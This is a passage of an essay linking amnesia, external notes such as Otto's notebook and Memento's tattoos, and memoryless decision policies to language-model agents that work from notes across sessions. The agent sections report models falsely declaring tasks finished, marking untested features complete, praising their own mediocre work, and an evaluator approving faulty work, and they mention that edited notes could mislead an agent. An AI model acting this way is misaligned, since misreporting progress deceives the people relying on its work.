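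Crossing out his earlier entries was consistent with what Wearing believed. Suppose he wrote at ten past two that he was awake for the first time, and wrote the same thing at half past two. The two entries can't both be true, and he was certain of the second. He was right to reject the first entry's claim that he was awake for the first time, but he also rejected the fact that he had been awake at ten past two.

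His wife Deborah thought he had this impression because he had no evidence of having been awake before. But his diary was evidence, so that can't be the whole explanation. Someone who wakes from an anaesthetic and finds a page in her own handwriting, dated an hour ago, will probably conclude that she was awake then and has forgotten it. Angie drew a similar conclusion whenever she opened a folder.

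Wilson and two colleagues concluded in 1995 that Wearing's belief, which had by then lasted more than nine years, was probably a delusion (a belief held despite strong evidence against it) and not a consequence of his amnesia. The question was still open in 2008, when Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur returned to the case in *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia*. The paper's subtitle lists three possibilities: delusion, impaired consciousness or coping strategy. Impaired consciousness would mean that he was accurately describing a strange experience, while a coping strategy would mean that the belief helped him, perhaps by explaining the gap in his memory.

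Servais and colleagues favour an explanation based on consciousness. At a hospital in Toulouse, they saw two men and a woman, aged between 45 and 54, who said similar things. All three had severe amnesia after autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. One of the men said he felt as if he had just woken from a three-minute nap. The researchers suggest that memory normally joins each moment of experience to the one before. When damage on both sides of the brain breaks that connection, the patient is still fully conscious of the present but experiences it as a new beginning.

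Amnesia alone may not be enough to cause sudden awakenings. Servais and colleagues note that people with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer's disease don't usually report them. H.M. often said that his state was "like waking from a dream", but the researchers who worked with him took this as a stock phrase, and no one can now tell whether he had the same experience. Servais and colleagues suspect that the brain damage must be sudden and extend beyond the hippocampus. They present this as a hypothesis because it rests on only three patients.

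The two men among their patients found the experience peculiar, while the woman, like Wearing, did not seem to question it. So a person can feel that they have just woken without being convinced that they have. Wearing's case may therefore need one explanation for the feeling and another for his failure to doubt it, in which case the delusion and consciousness accounts could both be partly right.

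For a long project, Wearing's belief that he had not been conscious the day before would have been a worse obstacle than his forgetting. If he had been repainting a house and found the note "You finished the north wall yesterday", he would have had to reject it. He might have accepted "The north wall is finished", because that doesn't mention him and he could check it by looking. This is a guess, but it suggests that notes for such a patient should describe the work and leave out who did it.

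### Otto's notebook and the conditions for belief

The best-known account of when a note can serve as a memory is *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. It compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the address there and goes to 53rd Street too.

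Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was already in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook did for him what memory did for Inga. They judge both cases by a rule that Clark later called the parity principle: a process that would clearly count as part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens outside the head.

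The obvious objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe the address itself when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without thinking about it. Otto uses his notebook in the same way, so mentioning it in every explanation of what he does adds complexity without explaining anything more.

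Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. They conclude that this belief is not in the head, since the two men differ only in their notebooks.

Not every piece of writing near a person counts. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- when the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it;
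- he can get at the information easily;
- he automatically believes what he reads in it;
- he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are less sure about the last of these, since a person might acquire a belief subliminally or through memory tampering. Clark's later reply to critics, *Memento's Revenge*, lists only the other three.

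Wearing had his diary with him and wrote in it constantly, but he apparently didn't consult it. He used it to announce what he had just discovered. Otto, by contrast, checks his notebook before saying that he doesn't know an address. Wearing had nothing to look up, because he already felt certain that he had been unconscious until that moment.

Wearing could easily access his last entry, which might be only a line or two above the new one. He also met the condition about the past, since he had been convinced of each entry when he wrote it. But he failed the condition of automatic belief, because his own earlier words had no effect on what he thought.

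Clark thinks that if someone began to alter Otto's notebook, and Otto noticed and grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. He thinks the same would happen if Otto's suspicions were unfounded, and compares this to a person who starts to suspect that aliens are inserting thoughts into his head. Wearing resembled Otto with unfounded suspicions. But his distrust is recorded only for entries about being awake, which doesn't establish that no note could have been any use to him. J.C. and Angie have the trust he lacked, and act on their notes without checking whether they remember writing them.

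### Objections to counting the notebook

The philosopher Brie Gertler considers Clark and Chalmers's claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain more contentious than their claim about tools such as calculators. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have been the argument's most persistent critics. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the body, but deny that anyone has shown that human minds do.

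One of Adams and Aizawa's reasons is that a state counts as cognitive only if it has underived meaning, which doesn't depend on convention. They say thoughts have such meaning, but the marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people have agreed on how to use them. Clark replies that people sometimes think with conventional signs in their heads, as when they picture overlapping circles to work out how two groups are related. He also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them when needed. Few people would deny that these images were part of the Martians' memories. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how far every part of a thought process needs underived meaning, which weakens their objection.

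Their scientific objection is stronger. Human memory follows certain regularities that a notebook doesn't. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. Otto also has to move his hands and eyes to use his notebook, while Inga can remember without doing so. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting laws cover people together with all their photo albums, tattoos and notepads. Clark answers that the processes inside the head are a mixed collection too, and that a science can be useful without being as unified as physics. He adds that he and Chalmers claimed only that what Otto reads guides his reasoning and behaviour as a remembered fact would, not that a notebook works like a brain.

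This reply protects the comparison between Otto and Inga, but if a notebook has to resemble memory only in how it guides behaviour, calling it memory doesn't tell anyone how well it will work. Clark points out that, unlike memories, entries don't shift or merge while the notebook is closed. That makes them more faithful, but it also means no entry will come to mind by itself when Otto passes the museum.

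Adams and Aizawa also accuse their opponents of a simple fallacy, inferring that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is connected to the thinker. They illustrate it with a joke, which Clark quotes at the start of another of his replies, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*: Why did the pencil think that two and two make four? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa complain that Clark had not answered this. But Clark and Chalmers require more than a connection. Wearing was connected to his diary for years, yet under their conditions its statements that he had been awake were not among his beliefs.

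Robert Rupert, who contributed a chapter on language to the essay collection *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), takes the more cautious view that people depend very heavily on tools in their surroundings, but that the tools stay outside the mind. This view can account for everything Otto does. It also gives a natural description of aids that go wrong. If Angie misses a deadline because her calendar and her folder don't match, anyone explaining the mistake will have to mention both. Clark could reply that people also mention Inga's memory when it fails her, so this point doesn't favor either view.

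### Whose goal a note carries

Otto already wants to see the exhibition, and his notebook supplies only a belief about where it is. At least in Clark's later version, his illness is mild enough for him to remember that wish while he looks up the address. Someone with J.C.'s memory might forget halfway down the street why he had gone out, and would then need a note of the goal as well as the address. Clark and Chalmers suggest that some desires might also be held outside a person, for example by a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals, but they don't develop the idea.

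In Angie's case, the goal came from the folder. When she woke on the imagined Tuesday, she didn't know she had a test to get to the printers, so it would be odd to say that this aim was in her brain. It would be just as odd to say that the folder was trying to get the test printed, because although a folder can hold a plan, it can't react when Paul turns out to be three passages short.

Another of Clark's critics, Keith Butler, thinks this difference is decisive. He argues that even if a notebook contributes to what a person does, the brain makes the final decision, so the notebook lies outside the mind. Clark replies that most of the brain doesn't make the final decision either. If only the frontal lobes do, Butler's test would leave a person's own long-term memories out of the mind. This is a good answer about where the mind stops, but it doesn't show that a store and a decision-maker contribute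 equally to pursuing a goal. Angie made the decisions herself, in the minutes when she had the facts in front of her, and the folder let her continue on Tuesday what she had been doing on Monday.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher offer another way to decide the matter. They deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy of the pencil, and they think that cognition spreads across a person and a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its symbols mean. Angie seems to carry most of that responsibility herself, since she has to notice when two of her notes conflict and correct one of them. So it seems reasonable to call the goal hers and to say that she needs the notebook to keep it.

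Nobody has to settle this to judge whether a system without lasting memories can pursue a goal from one session to the next. If the notebook is not part of Angie, then she has no lasting memory of yesterday but still continues yesterday's work, so the claim that this is impossible is false. If Clark is right and the notebook is part of her, a defender of the claim can say that Angie is no counterexample, because with her folders she does have a lasting memory. But by the same reasoning, a language model has a lasting memory if its application saves its notes and supplies them again. The claim would then not apply to that model, but only to systems that have no notes or that, like Wearing, have notes and don't believe them.

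It is inconsistent to say that Angie's folders keep her from being memoryless, but that a model with saved notes is memoryless because its weights never change. Natangelo comes close to this inconsistency by treating chatbots and patients differently.

### Leonard's false note

People act on a note they trust, whether or not it is true. Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, objects to the extended mind on roughly these grounds. He argues that notebooks are in a public space where other people can alter them, so a sensible person is more cautious about what he reads than about what he remembers. Clark agrees that the danger matters but answers that people often drop their guard. For instance, viewers of a film clip can miss a large change in the scene while they attend to something else, because they rely on the scene to stay the same. Memories in the brain can be tampered with too, as when an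 experimenter's clever question gives a witness a false memory of the colour of a car. Clark suggests that if Otto doesn't worry about forged entries, his notebook may be as secure as it needs to be.

Leonard Shelby, the hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, relies on notes that are not secure enough. He is a former insurance investigator who has formed no new memories since an attack in his home, and he is hunting the attacker, who he believes also killed his wife. He saves tattoos for the most important facts. Another character tells him that he doesn't know anything, because in ten minutes he will have forgotten their conversation. Clark opens *Memento's Revenge* with this scene and argues that Leonard's notes and tattoos could count as additions to his knowledge if he meets the same conditions as Otto.

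The plot depends on the ways these notes fail. A woman called Natalie removes the pens from her house, provokes Leonard until he hits her, and waits outside in her car until he has forgotten. Then she comes back in, shows him her bruises and blames another man, whom Leonard agrees to deal with. Natalie forges no notes but prevents him from writing down what happened, and no condition about how he treats his existing notes would protect him from that.

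Leonard's deception of himself is worse. Teddy, a police officer who has been helping him, says that Leonard found and killed the attacker long ago and that Teddy has been giving him new targets ever since, though the film leaves some doubt about how much of this is true. Leonard can't bear it, so he burns photographs that would remind him of what he has done, writes on Teddy's picture that he should not believe Teddy's lies, and records Teddy's number plate as a fact about the killer. Once he has forgotten doing this, he has the number tattooed on his thigh, traces it with Natalie's help, and shoots Teddy.

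Leonard's tattoo of the number plate meets three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting as a belief that the plate is the killer's, because he consults his tattoos before he acts, can hardly lose them, and accepts what they say. It fails only the condition that he sincerely accepted the information in the past, since he knew when he wrote the number down that it was not evidence of the killer's identity. Wearing, by contrast, meant what he wrote in his diary but later rejected it.

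Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry planted in his notebook, and they don't give a firm answer. Leonard's story suggests that Otto would, because it is hard to explain why Leonard shoots Teddy without saying that he believes Teddy is the killer. So Clark was probably right to leave sincere acceptance off his later list, at least if the list is meant for deciding what counts as a belief. But sincere acceptance is the most useful of the four criteria for testing whether a note deserves to be believed.

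How the number got onto Leonard's list also affects whose goal he is pursuing. When he wrote the note, he wanted a reason to go on hunting, and he chose Teddy. The later Leonard wants to punish his wife's killer, and he works towards that intelligently, following up the number and comparing it with his other facts. He has the same character and the same grief, but he would probably not shoot Teddy if he knew where the number came from. A note can preserve someone's goal and still lead him to do something he would reject if he had the facts.

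The film is fiction, so it is evidence only of what could happen, and it is not a reliable guide to amnesia. Leonard says that he remembers everything up to the attack. Lemonick points out that real patients almost always have some retrograde amnesia too, so a real Leonard might not have remembered his wife's last months, let alone the attack. The film does hint that some of his memories of her are wrong. It is more accurate about habit. Leonard says habit makes his life possible, and people with amnesia do continue to acquire habits.

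As a safeguard, Leonard trusts only notes in his own handwriting. This protects him from a crude forger, but not from Natalie, who kept him from writing, or from himself. Anyone able to edit a language-model agent's notes could mislead it too, and typed text has no handwriting to check. A better precaution would be to record where each fact came from. If Leonard had made it a rule to write down how he learned every number, he would have had to invent a source for this one, and the later Leonard, a trained investigator, could have checked it.

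## Patients who ate twice: why a finished task must leave a record

In the film *Memento*, if Teddy is telling the truth, Leonard Shelby took his revenge long ago and is still hunting because he has no record of it. Similarly, some real people with amnesia finish lunch, forget it, and eat a second one if somebody offers it. They would have less trouble washing a pile of dishes, because the pile shows how much they have done.

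### Three lunches

Rozin and colleagues (1998), in *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?*, tested two men who remembered almost nothing that had happened more than a minute earlier. On three occasions, they gave each man lunch, offered him a second 10 to 30 minutes after he finished, and offered him a third after a similar interval. Both men readily ate the second lunch and usually began the third.

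The New Daily's *Why the obese keep right on eating* (2023) quotes a more detailed New York Times report. Two control subjects refused the second lunch, saying, in effect, that the offer was crazy because they had just eaten. Twenty minutes after eating much of his third lunch, the patient R.H. said he was going out for a walk and "a good meal".

R.H.'s remark is more telling than the number of lunches because he seems to have thought of the walk himself, whereas a man with no memory of eating might accept a plate of food just out of politeness. He still wanted to eat and could plan how to do it, but he had no record of having already eaten.

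Rozin and colleagues think that memory of the last meal is one of the main things that start and stop anyone's eating. Two patients can't establish that, but experiments with healthy people offer some support. The review *Cognitive Control of Eating* describes experiments in which people ate a fixed lunch in a laboratory and had to recall it two or three hours later. They then ate fewer snacks than people who recalled the previous day's lunch. However, *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans* points out that the instruction to recall a meal is artificial, and some volunteers may have guessed what the researchers expected. *Postmeal Optogenetic Inhibition of Dorsal or Ventral Hippocampal Pyramidal Neurons* reports that rodents, which can't guess what researchers expect, ate more later if cells in their hippocampus were silenced just after a meal. Silencing the cells during a meal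 did not change how much the animals ate at that meal, as one would expect if the treatment disrupted memory of the meal and not appetite.

H.M. also ate twice, but his case is harder to interpret. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* (Stevenson and Boutelle, 2024) describes how he rated himself before and after meals for six days, on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. His ratings stayed around 50 both before and after he ate. All eight people in a comparison group, some of them with brain injuries, felt fuller after eating. When researchers offered H.M. a second main meal almost immediately after the first, he ate everything except the salad, and his rating rose from 50 to 75. That was the only time he reported any change after a meal. He also never complained of hunger when testing ran well past his mealtimes.

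So H.M. seems to have had trouble sensing hunger as well as remembering food. Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985), in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, compared him with five other people with amnesia and concluded that his memory loss was not responsible. They blamed the loss of both amygdalae, structures next to the hippocampus that his surgeon had also removed. Later animal studies count against that explanation. According to *Hippocampal-dependent appetitive control is impaired by experimental exposure to a Western-style diet*, damage to the hippocampus alone makes animals worse at telling hunger from fullness. Even if hippocampal damage was responsible, forgetting the first dinner may not be the only reason H.M. ate the second. R.H. is a much clearer example of a motive that persists because the person has no record of having satisfied it.

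The first meal left physical traces in these patients, but a full stomach did not stop them from eating again. People usually find a food less appealing just after eating it, while other foods keep their appeal. *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals* reports that this effect was normal in patients who could not remember eating, but it can only steer someone from one food to another. Stevenson and Boutelle think that people learn in childhood what bodily signals such as a full stomach mean, and that the medial temporal lobes help them use that knowledge. If so, a patient may have a full stomach and be unable to recognize it as good evidence that he has had lunch. Clive Wearing had a similar problem with his diary, which contained evidence that he had been awake but did not persuade him.

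### Acting only on what is in view

Suppose a woman with severe amnesia is washing up after a family dinner. The phone rings, and when she comes back she has forgotten what she was doing. She sees dirty plates and a rack of clean ones. If she follows the rule "if there is a dirty plate, wash it, and otherwise stop", she can finish however often the phone rings. A similar rule for lunch, "if there is a plate of food, eat it", fails because a fresh plate looks the same whether it is her first or her third.

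A memoryless policy is a rule that chooses each action from the current observation alone. Mathematicians usually study such policies in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each moment the world is in one of several states. The agent takes an action, which brings a reward and moves the world to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent sees an observation rather than the state itself, and two different states may produce the same observation. If every state looked different, some memoryless policy would do as well as any policy with a memory.

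Two states that look alike are enough to cause serious trouble. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two actions, A and B. With a dollar at stake on each turn, it works like this:

- in the first state, A earns a dollar and leads to the second state;
- in the second state, B earns a dollar and leads back to the first;
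- the wrong action costs a dollar and leaves the state as it was.

An agent that starts in the first state and always chooses A earns one dollar and then loses one on every later turn, so it is down eight dollars after ten turns. If it tosses a coin each time, it breaks even on average. If it alternates between A and B, it earns ten dollars, but it has to know which action it took last. The gap between these results grows without limit as the stakes rise.

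*Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) credits Michael Littman with the general results, from 1994. He used a maze to show that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the whole history. He also proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This difficulty affects whoever designs the policy, but the woman at the sink can easily follow her rule once she has it.

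Littman's maze is a worst case, and memoryless policies often do quite well. In 60% of the test problems in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with a full history, which surprised the researchers. But *My Brain is Full* (2013) describes problems in which even a small memory gave significantly better results than none. These are all artificial problems, so we can't use the 60% to estimate how many household tasks resemble the washing-up.

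Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, have tried to measure how much memory the surroundings can replace. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that another observation came earlier. For example, when a reader finds the corner of a page folded down, she knows that she once saw that page unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete at least one observation and still predict the next equally well. If her children sometimes fold pages for fun, the fold is still a useful clue, but it is no longer an artifact because it doesn't guarantee that she saw the page unfolded.

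Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which simple learning programs searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. When the shortest path was visible, a program with 16 adjustable numbers for each action earned more reward than one with 64 did without a visible path. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a marked shortest path shows the way even to a newcomer and doesn't record what the program has done. In another experiment, the path formed as the program moved around, which is closer to the dishes. The researchers report that the programs needed less memory there too.

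### A switch, a list and a tape

When an agent can't tell from its surroundings how far a task has got, it can change them to show its progress. People do this when they write a shopping list or leave a book by the front door to remember to take it to work. Both examples come from *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999), which applies the idea to a cart that drives back and forth along a line of five places. The cart collects a load at one end and delivers it at the other, but it cannot sense whether it is carrying anything. Each of the three places in between looks the same on the way out as on the way back, so without memory the cart cannot reliably choose which way to go.

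One switch solves the problem. The cart turns the switch on at the unloading point and drives right while it is on. At the loading point, the cart turns the switch off and drives left. The cart still follows a memoryless rule, but it now observes the switch as well as its location. With enough switches, the best memoryless rule lets the cart and its switches together perform as well as any system could in that setting. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that any policy with a finite memory can be described as a memoryless policy plus an external store. Whether the switch is part of the cart is the same question as whether Otto's notebook is part of Otto, and the answer doesn't affect whether the cart delivers its load.

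Longer tasks may need a longer record. Boaz Barak argues that even arbitrarily complex calculations can be split into pieces that each need only a limited context, because this is how a Turing machine works. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed number of internal states and a tape of as many squares as the calculation needs. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. A fixed table then determines, from that symbol and the current state, what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next. Given enough time, such machines can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. Someone adding two 1,000-digit numbers on paper works in much the same way, since at each column she needs only the two digits and whether to carry a one.

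A Turing machine keeps its internal state from one step to the next, but a patient might lose hers if someone spoke to her. She can write the state down too, by putting a small 1 above the next column. Everything she needs is then on the paper, so she can stop anywhere.

She might also miscopy a digit. Barak answers that computer scientists can compute reliably despite errors, for example by using error-correcting codes, which store information with enough repetition to repair some mistakes. Angie's habit of writing things down twice was a crude form of this. If her two copies disagreed, she would know there was a mistake but not which copy was wrong. With three copies, she could have gone with the majority.

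Barak's argument is sound, but it proves only that such a system is possible, given a correct table of rules and enough time. A patient whose notebook contains all the right information might still choose badly, or spend the whole day reading it.

### One pill a day

The value of a record is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the woman must take one pill a day from an ordinary bottle. She thinks of it four times a day, and each time she can't tell from anything in the kitchen whether she has already taken one or how many times she has checked that day. If she always takes a pill when she checks, she takes four a day, and if she never does, she takes none. She does better by deciding at random each time, as in the example with A and B.

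Let q be the probability that she takes a pill at any one check. The probability that she takes one at the first check and not at the other three is q(1 − q)^3. She could equally take her only pill at the second, third or fourth check, so the probability of exactly one pill is

4q(1 − q)^3

This is highest when q = 1/4, where it equals 27/64, or about 0.42. A smaller q leads to too many days without a pill, and a larger q causes too many double doses.

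| Rule at each check | No pill | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Never take one | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Take one with probability 1/4 | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Take the pill in today's compartment, if there is one | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Checking more often slightly lowers her chance of taking exactly one pill a day. With ten checks a day, her best choice is to take a pill with probability 1/10 each time, and she then gets exactly one on only 39% of days. As the number of checks grows, the figure falls towards 37%. Without a record, a conscientious patient who checks often would therefore do worse than a careless one who checks less, if each chose the best probability for her number of checks.

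In the last row of the table, a pillbox with a compartment for each day raises the probability to 1, provided that someone has filled it correctly, she can find out what day it is, and she swallows what she takes out. She can then check as often as she likes. Her memory has not improved and her rule is still memoryless, but the two situations she could not tell apart now look different.

An alarm could also help. If she takes a pill only when it rings at eight, she will get exactly one a day without keeping a record. But if the phone rings at the same moment, by twenty past eight she can't tell whether she took the pill before she answered. A pager like NeuroPage can remind her to take the pill at the right time, but it doesn't record whether she took it.

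### Whether to record before or after

Now suppose she has a paper chart instead of a pillbox and ticks off each day. Taking the pill and ticking the chart are separate actions, so someone could interrupt her between them. If she ticked the chart first, she will later see the tick and miss her dose. If she took the pill first, she will later see no tick and take another.

Suppose that each time, there is a one-in-ten chance that an interruption between the two actions makes her forget what she was doing. If she ticks first, she takes exactly one pill on 90% of days and none on the other 10%. If she ticks afterwards, she also takes exactly one on 90% of days, but on the other 10% she takes at least two, and on 1% of all days at least three. Since both orders give the right dose equally often, she should choose according to which mistake does more harm, ticking first if a double dose is more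 dangerous and afterwards if a missed dose is.

Software engineers face the same choice when a program might crash halfway through a job. They call the first policy "at most once" and the second "at least once". The choice also arises with coding agents' progress files, since a session can end after the agent finishes a step but before it records the step.

One solution is to record an action in the same step that performs it. Peshkin and colleagues compare two designs for an agent's external memory, which is made of switches. In one, changing a switch takes a turn of its own. In the other, the agent can change its switches in the same turn as another action. They usually prefer the first because it is simpler to learn. With ten switches, the second multiplies the number of possible actions by 1,024. They were concerned about lost time, not interruptions, but the second design also leaves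 no gap between an action and its record in which an interruption could do harm.

A pillbox comes close to the second design, because taking the pill out empties the compartment. But she could put the pill down to answer the phone and forget to swallow it. The empty compartment would then mislead her just as an early tick would, though she might notice the pill on the counter.

She could also draw half a cross on the chart before she takes the pill and the other half afterwards. A complete cross means she has taken it, and a blank means she hasn't started. Half a cross means something interrupted her, so she knows to look for other evidence, such as the number of pills left. If she wrote on the bottle that it held 30 pills on the first of the month, and she has made no mistakes since, then on the tenth there should be 21 left before she takes that day's pill and 20 after.

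For some tasks the order hardly matters, because doing them twice is harmless. Washing a clean plate again wastes a little water. Rewording an instruction can sometimes make it safe to repeat. A patient who reads "turn the heating up two degrees" may do it four times in an evening, but she can safely follow "set the heating to 20 degrees" every time she reads it.

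## Language-model agents that work from notes across fresh contexts

Developers now build language-model agents that work on one task for hours or days by leaving notes for later sessions. They often compare these agents to patients with amnesia. InfoQ (2026) quotes Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner, who says long-running agents fail because "every new context window is amnesia".

Agents are easier to experiment on than patients. Nobody could take away Angie's folders for a month, or give her a different personality and the same folders. A developer can do something like both to an agent by changing what it reads or by running the same software with a different model. An agent's notes, the fixed instructions its developers supply in every session, and its trained dispositions (what its weights make it tend to do) can each keep it on a task. Some published comparisons change only one of these,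 but the coverage is patchy.

### A software project in shifts

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how the company got its model Claude to work on large programs. It compares this work to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In the main example, a user asks for a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, a job too big for one context window.

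With only that request and automatic compaction, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways. First, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway, leaving a half-built feature with no explanation. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Second, in sessions later in a project, it would see that much of the app already worked and declare the job finished. R.H. ate a second lunch because he had no record of the first, whereas Claude had a record of progress but took it to mean the work was complete.

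Anthropic's remedy begins with a special prompt for the first session, which sets up:

- a list of more than 200 features that the finished site needs, all with the status "failing", and steps for checking each one;
- a progress file, where each session logs what it did;
- a script that starts the app;
- a first entry in git, a program that stores successive versions of the code, each with a short message about what changed.

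Every session after the first receives the same prompt, which differs from the first session's. The agent checks which folder it is in, then reads the progress file, the recent git messages and the feature list. It starts the app, opens a chat, sends a message and checks for a reply. If something is broken, it repairs that first. Then it picks the most important feature still marked "failing" and works only on that. When the feature passes its checks, the agent updates its status, commits the code to git with a descriptive message, and adds a summary to the progress file.

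The agent may change only the status in the feature list and is told that removing or editing the tests is unacceptable. Anthropic stores the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

This routine records a feature after testing it, like the patient who ticks her chart after taking the pill, but here an interruption between the two steps usually leads only to a repeated test. Marking a feature as complete too early is worse, because every later session would skip it even though it didn't work. Claude often made this mistake after testing bits of code, without noticing that the feature failed when someone used the site. Anthropic gave it a tool for operating a web browser and told it to test as a human user would, and its work improved greatly. It still couldn't see one kind of pop-up window, and features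 that relied on those windows tended to have more bugs.

Anthropic describes these failures but does not report how often any of them occurred before or after the changes, so readers cannot tell from its account how well the remedy works.

The notes record which features exist and what happened last time, information the agent would otherwise lack. The instructions set out the routine, including reading the notes. Angie needed a habit of opening her calendar, but the instructions remind this agent to read its notes at the start of every session. The weights supply the programming skill and the judgement about which feature matters most. Anthropic says in a footnote that the "agent" that sets up the project and the one that builds it differ only in their first prompt, so changing the instructions was enough to switch the same model from planning to building.

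These agents pursue a goal across sessions. They choose work because it brings the site closer to completion, and they change their plans when they find a fault. A person supplied the goal in one sentence, and the agent in the first session turned it into 200 testable requirements.

### Removing one part at a time

In 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic published tests of a more elaborate system, in which one agent plans an app, a second builds it and a third evaluates it. When he first tried to simplify the system, he removed so much at once that he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed one part at a time.

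An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a trained tendency to wrap up its work too soon when it thought it was nearing the end of its context window. Developers call this "context anxiety", though the name describes behaviour and isn't evidence of a feeling. Compaction didn't fix the problem, but clearing the window and starting a new session with a written handover did, so this model worked better after losing its whole context than with a summary of what it had done. When Rajasekaran switched to Opus 4.5, the tendency largely disappeared, and he dropped the fresh starts and let one session run with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to argue that developers' assumptions about what a model can't do become outdated.

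With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the instruction to build one feature at a time, which Anthropic had called critical in November 2025. The builder still worked coherently for more than two hours. The planner remained useful because without it, the builder started work straight away and produced an app with fewer features.

The evaluator mattered because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It would find a real fault, reason that it was minor, and approve the work, so Rajasekaran had to rewrite its instructions several times. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the builder made a music program, and the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. After another round of work, the evaluator still found three gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. If the builder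 had listed recording as finished in a progress file, the file would have been wrong.

Rajasekaran also gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to the full system. yx-yan, in *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable, apart from a wall too high to jump. Because each was run only once and the full system cost more than 20 times as much, the comparison gives little evidence of which part made the difference.

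Anthropic removed over 80% of the fixed instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The weights now provide much of the guidance that the instructions used to. But Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that some of the old, strongly worded guidance was meant to prevent disasters such as deleting files. A coding evaluation might miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 sessions. The same post describes new ways for Claude to load and share information between sessions, so shorter instructions have not made stored information redundant.

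Telling an agent clearly what counts as finished still seems to help. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that success rates rose by up to 10 points when developers could define the outcome they wanted in advance, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own products, and outsiders would need to repeat them. Even so, they give reason to be cautious about inferring a model's character from its behaviour. Anthropic's guide for developers suggests telling Claude to be as persistent as possible and never to stop a task early. Someone watching an agent with that instruction work through the night can't tell how much of its persistence comes from the weights and how much from the instruction.

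### Pokémon and the missing two levels

Claude has played a Pokémon video game over thousands of steps, far more than its context window can hold. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes how Claude kept notes outside the window and read them after each context reset.

In one example Anthropic gives, Claude noted that it had spent 1,234 steps training in one area and that Pikachu, one of the game's creatures, had gained eight levels towards a target of ten. Claude also mapped the places it had explored and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. After a context reset, it read its notes and continued training sessions that lasted hours.

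Much of the information in such a note is also in the game. An agent starting a new session can read Pikachu's level on the screen, as the woman at the sink can see how many plates are dirty. But the screen doesn't show that the agent was aiming for ten more levels in an earlier session. The note carries that goal into the new context. Without the note, the agent might stop two levels short, or train long past the target because it didn't know there was one.

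People set Claude to play, and the game's designers decided what counts as progress, but the target of ten levels probably came from the agent. If so, it differs from the coding agents' feature list, because the agent came up with the target on its own while playing in one session and adopted it in a later session because of a note.

According to Anthropic, nobody told Claude how to organise its notes, so the maps and tallies seem to reflect trained dispositions. The weights presumably also contain a good deal about Pokémon, which people have discussed online for decades. Someone with anterograde amnesia who had played as a child would have the same advantage. Anthropic says that strategies this long would be impossible with the context window alone. That is plausible, but its post doesn't report a run without notes for comparison. The post convincingly shows that an agent can use its own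 notes in this way, but it mentions no lost or mistaken entries, so readers can't tell how often the method fails.

### A vending business that lasts a year

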